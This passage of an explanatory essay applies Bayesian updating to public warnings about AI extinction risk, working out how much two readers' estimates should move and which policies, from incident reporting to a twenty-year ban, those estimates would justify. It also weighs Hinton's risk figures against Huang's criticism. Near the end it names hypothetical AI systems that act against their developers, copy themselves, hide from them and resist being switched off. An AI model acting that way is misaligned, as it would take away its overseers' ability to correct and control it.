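Suppose one reader initially puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 0.1 per cent, and another puts it at 5 per cent. Each then has to estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the September warnings would be if extinction were coming by 2036 than if it weren't.

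Someone who agrees with Ball or Bender that the culture of these companies would produce such warnings whether or not the danger is real might choose a ratio of 1. Someone more impressed by Hubinger's admission might put the chance of such warnings appearing by now at 60 per cent if the danger is real and 20 per cent if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 3.

The calm reader starts with odds of 1:999. A ratio of 3 raises them to 3:999, which is a probability of about 0.3 per cent (3 divided by 1,002). The same ratio raises the worried reader's odds from 1:19 to 3:19, which is about 13.6 per cent (3 divided by 22).

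| Starting estimate | After a ratio of 1 | After a ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 5% | 13.6% |

A reader's initial odds matter far more than the choice of ratio. The two readers' initial odds differ by a factor of about 53, while the choice of ratio changes either reader's odds by a factor of 3 at most. To bring the calm reader up to 10 per cent, the warnings would have to be about 111 times as likely if extinction were coming as if it were not. Nothing these three men said could justify a ratio that high, because many people in their position would plausibly say the same thing even if AI were going to turn out safe.

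The worried reader's 13.6 per cent is also questionable, because it is above the 10 per cent that Hubinger used as his lower limit. If this reader thinks Hubinger has already considered everything they know, and takes him to mean about 10 per cent, then agreeing with him completely would raise their estimate only to 10 per cent, which corresponds to a ratio of about 2.1. A higher estimate makes sense only for a reader who has other grounds for worry or who thinks Hubinger meant a good deal more than 10 per cent.

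A ratio of 3 therefore suits a reader who had believed that nobody inside the companies took extinction seriously and has now learned otherwise. A ratio of 1.5 is more reasonable for someone who had followed the debate. It would raise the calm reader's estimate to 0.15 per cent and the worried reader's to about 7.3 per cent.

### Which measures each reader should support

The next table compares the readers' estimates with the thresholds above which each measure is worth its cost. The costs and effects are the same invented ones as before.

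| Measure | Threshold | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% | 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 0.009% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring of the most capable systems | 0.02% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent evaluation before release | 0.04% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-year pause if a good test finds danger | 0.06% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency plans | 0.09% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
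| $50 billion research programme | 0.45% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unconditional one-year pause | 0.9% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty-year ban | 5.5% | No | No | No | Yes |

The calm reader should support the same five measures whether or not the warnings carried any weight, so the argument about Coxon's motives has no practical consequence for this reader. It would matter more to someone who started with a lower estimate, such as the 0.03 per cent chance of extinction by AI by 2050 that the median superforecaster gave in the 2022 tournament. Before counting the warnings, that person should support only the first two measures. If they give the warnings a ratio of 3, their estimate rises to just under 0.09 per cent, and they should also support independent evaluation and the conditional pause.

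For the worried reader, the ratio affects only the decision about a ban, and a ratio of about 1.1 is enough to make a ban better than doing nothing. Small differences in credibility matter less when the alternative is either kind of pause, because a ban is then the better choice only above about 6.5 per cent. The answer is even more sensitive to how well a ban would work. If a ban removed a tenth of the danger instead of half, the threshold for preferring it to doing nothing would rise to about 27 per cent, and neither reader should support it. A worried person deciding about a ban would therefore learn more from studying whether governments could enforce one than from studying Coxon.

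Hinton's proposal would be stricter than the evaluation in the table. He wants an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to require convincing statistical evidence, before a model is released, that it does more good than harm, according to 24 часа's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. That could work for common harms such as bad medical advice, but no trial can provide statistics on extinction, and a dangerous system might do its damage inside the company before anyone applied to release it.

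### Does Hinton contradict himself?

Jensen Huang said in September that Hinton's predictions were all wrong, and in October that Hinton's estimate of the risk had no basis in research. Hinton seemed to have already conceded the second point. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, why offer a number?

The two statements are compatible. A person with no reliable method can still have a rough opinion of how serious something is and express it as a number. Hinton told NDTV that his figure of 10 to 20 per cent was more of a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, NDTV Profit reported. In October he said he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He said you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10 per cent chance of rolling over.

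The comparison helps him show that the exact figure hardly matters, because most people would refuse a car with even a 1 per cent chance of rolling over. But giving up advanced AI might mean losing a great deal, whereas people lose very little by refusing to get into a car. Another difference is that people can measure a car's chance of rolling over by testing cars.

Hinton's case is weaker when he calls 1 per cent "very foolish". If he means that nobody is entitled to state such a low figure with confidence, he is right, but the same is true of 10 per cent. If he means that the risk is certainly higher than 1 per cent, ignorance can't support that claim. He needs a separate argument, and he has one, that people have never controlled anything more intelligent than themselves. Readers should judge that argument on its merits, because it doesn't follow from nobody knowing.

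Hinton put the point better in 2025, when he said that the chance of AI taking control was "very likely more than 1%" and very likely less than 99%. That range is very wide, but if a reader accepted 1% as the minimum and applied it to extinction within ten years, it would justify every measure in the table except the ban. Most of what Hinton recommends therefore doesn't depend on his 10% estimate.

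### What should change a reader's estimate

Hinton has since made a prediction that people can check, which is much of what Khlaaf asked for. Speaking to The Guardian, he compared the Hugging Face break-in with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and said that a "Chernobyl" would follow later in 2026 or in 2027. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, he meant an AI-driven attack that causes a massive blackout or paralyses the financial system for a week.

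Suppose such an event has a 40 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027 if AI is going to kill everyone by 2036, and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. If it happens, the reader who starts at 5 per cent should raise their estimate to about 17 per cent, and the reader who starts at 0.1 per cent should raise theirs to about 0.4 per cent. If 2027 ends without one, they should lower their estimates to about 3.4 and 0.07 per cent. These figures apply only to an event in which AI agents act against their developers' wishes. A blackout caused by criminals who used AI as a tool would be weaker evidence that people are losing control. If the shock led governments to impose effective safeguards, as Hinton hopes, part of the increase in each reader's estimate should be temporary.

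Coxon's remark about the end of 2027 could provide a similar test if he defined "out of control." Otherwise, his supporters and critics will both be able to claim they were right.

Other evidence could arrive sooner. A careful reader should become more worried if independent testers found a system that could copy itself, hide from its developers and resist being switched off, or if employees at several companies said separate test results were the reason for their fear. A virologist's finding that one of the proposed routes was practical would be stronger evidence than another machine-learning researcher's probability estimate. The estimate should fall if Anthropic published a plan for aligning superintelligence and outside critics tried but failed to show that it wouldn't work, if AI systems proved much worse at improving AI than the companies expect, or if investigators traced the break-ins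 to ordinary mistakes that engineers then fixed.

Another resignation from the same company, by someone who had read the same books and cited the same incidents, should barely change the estimate. The same is true of another claim of zero risk from a chief executive whose company sells chips.
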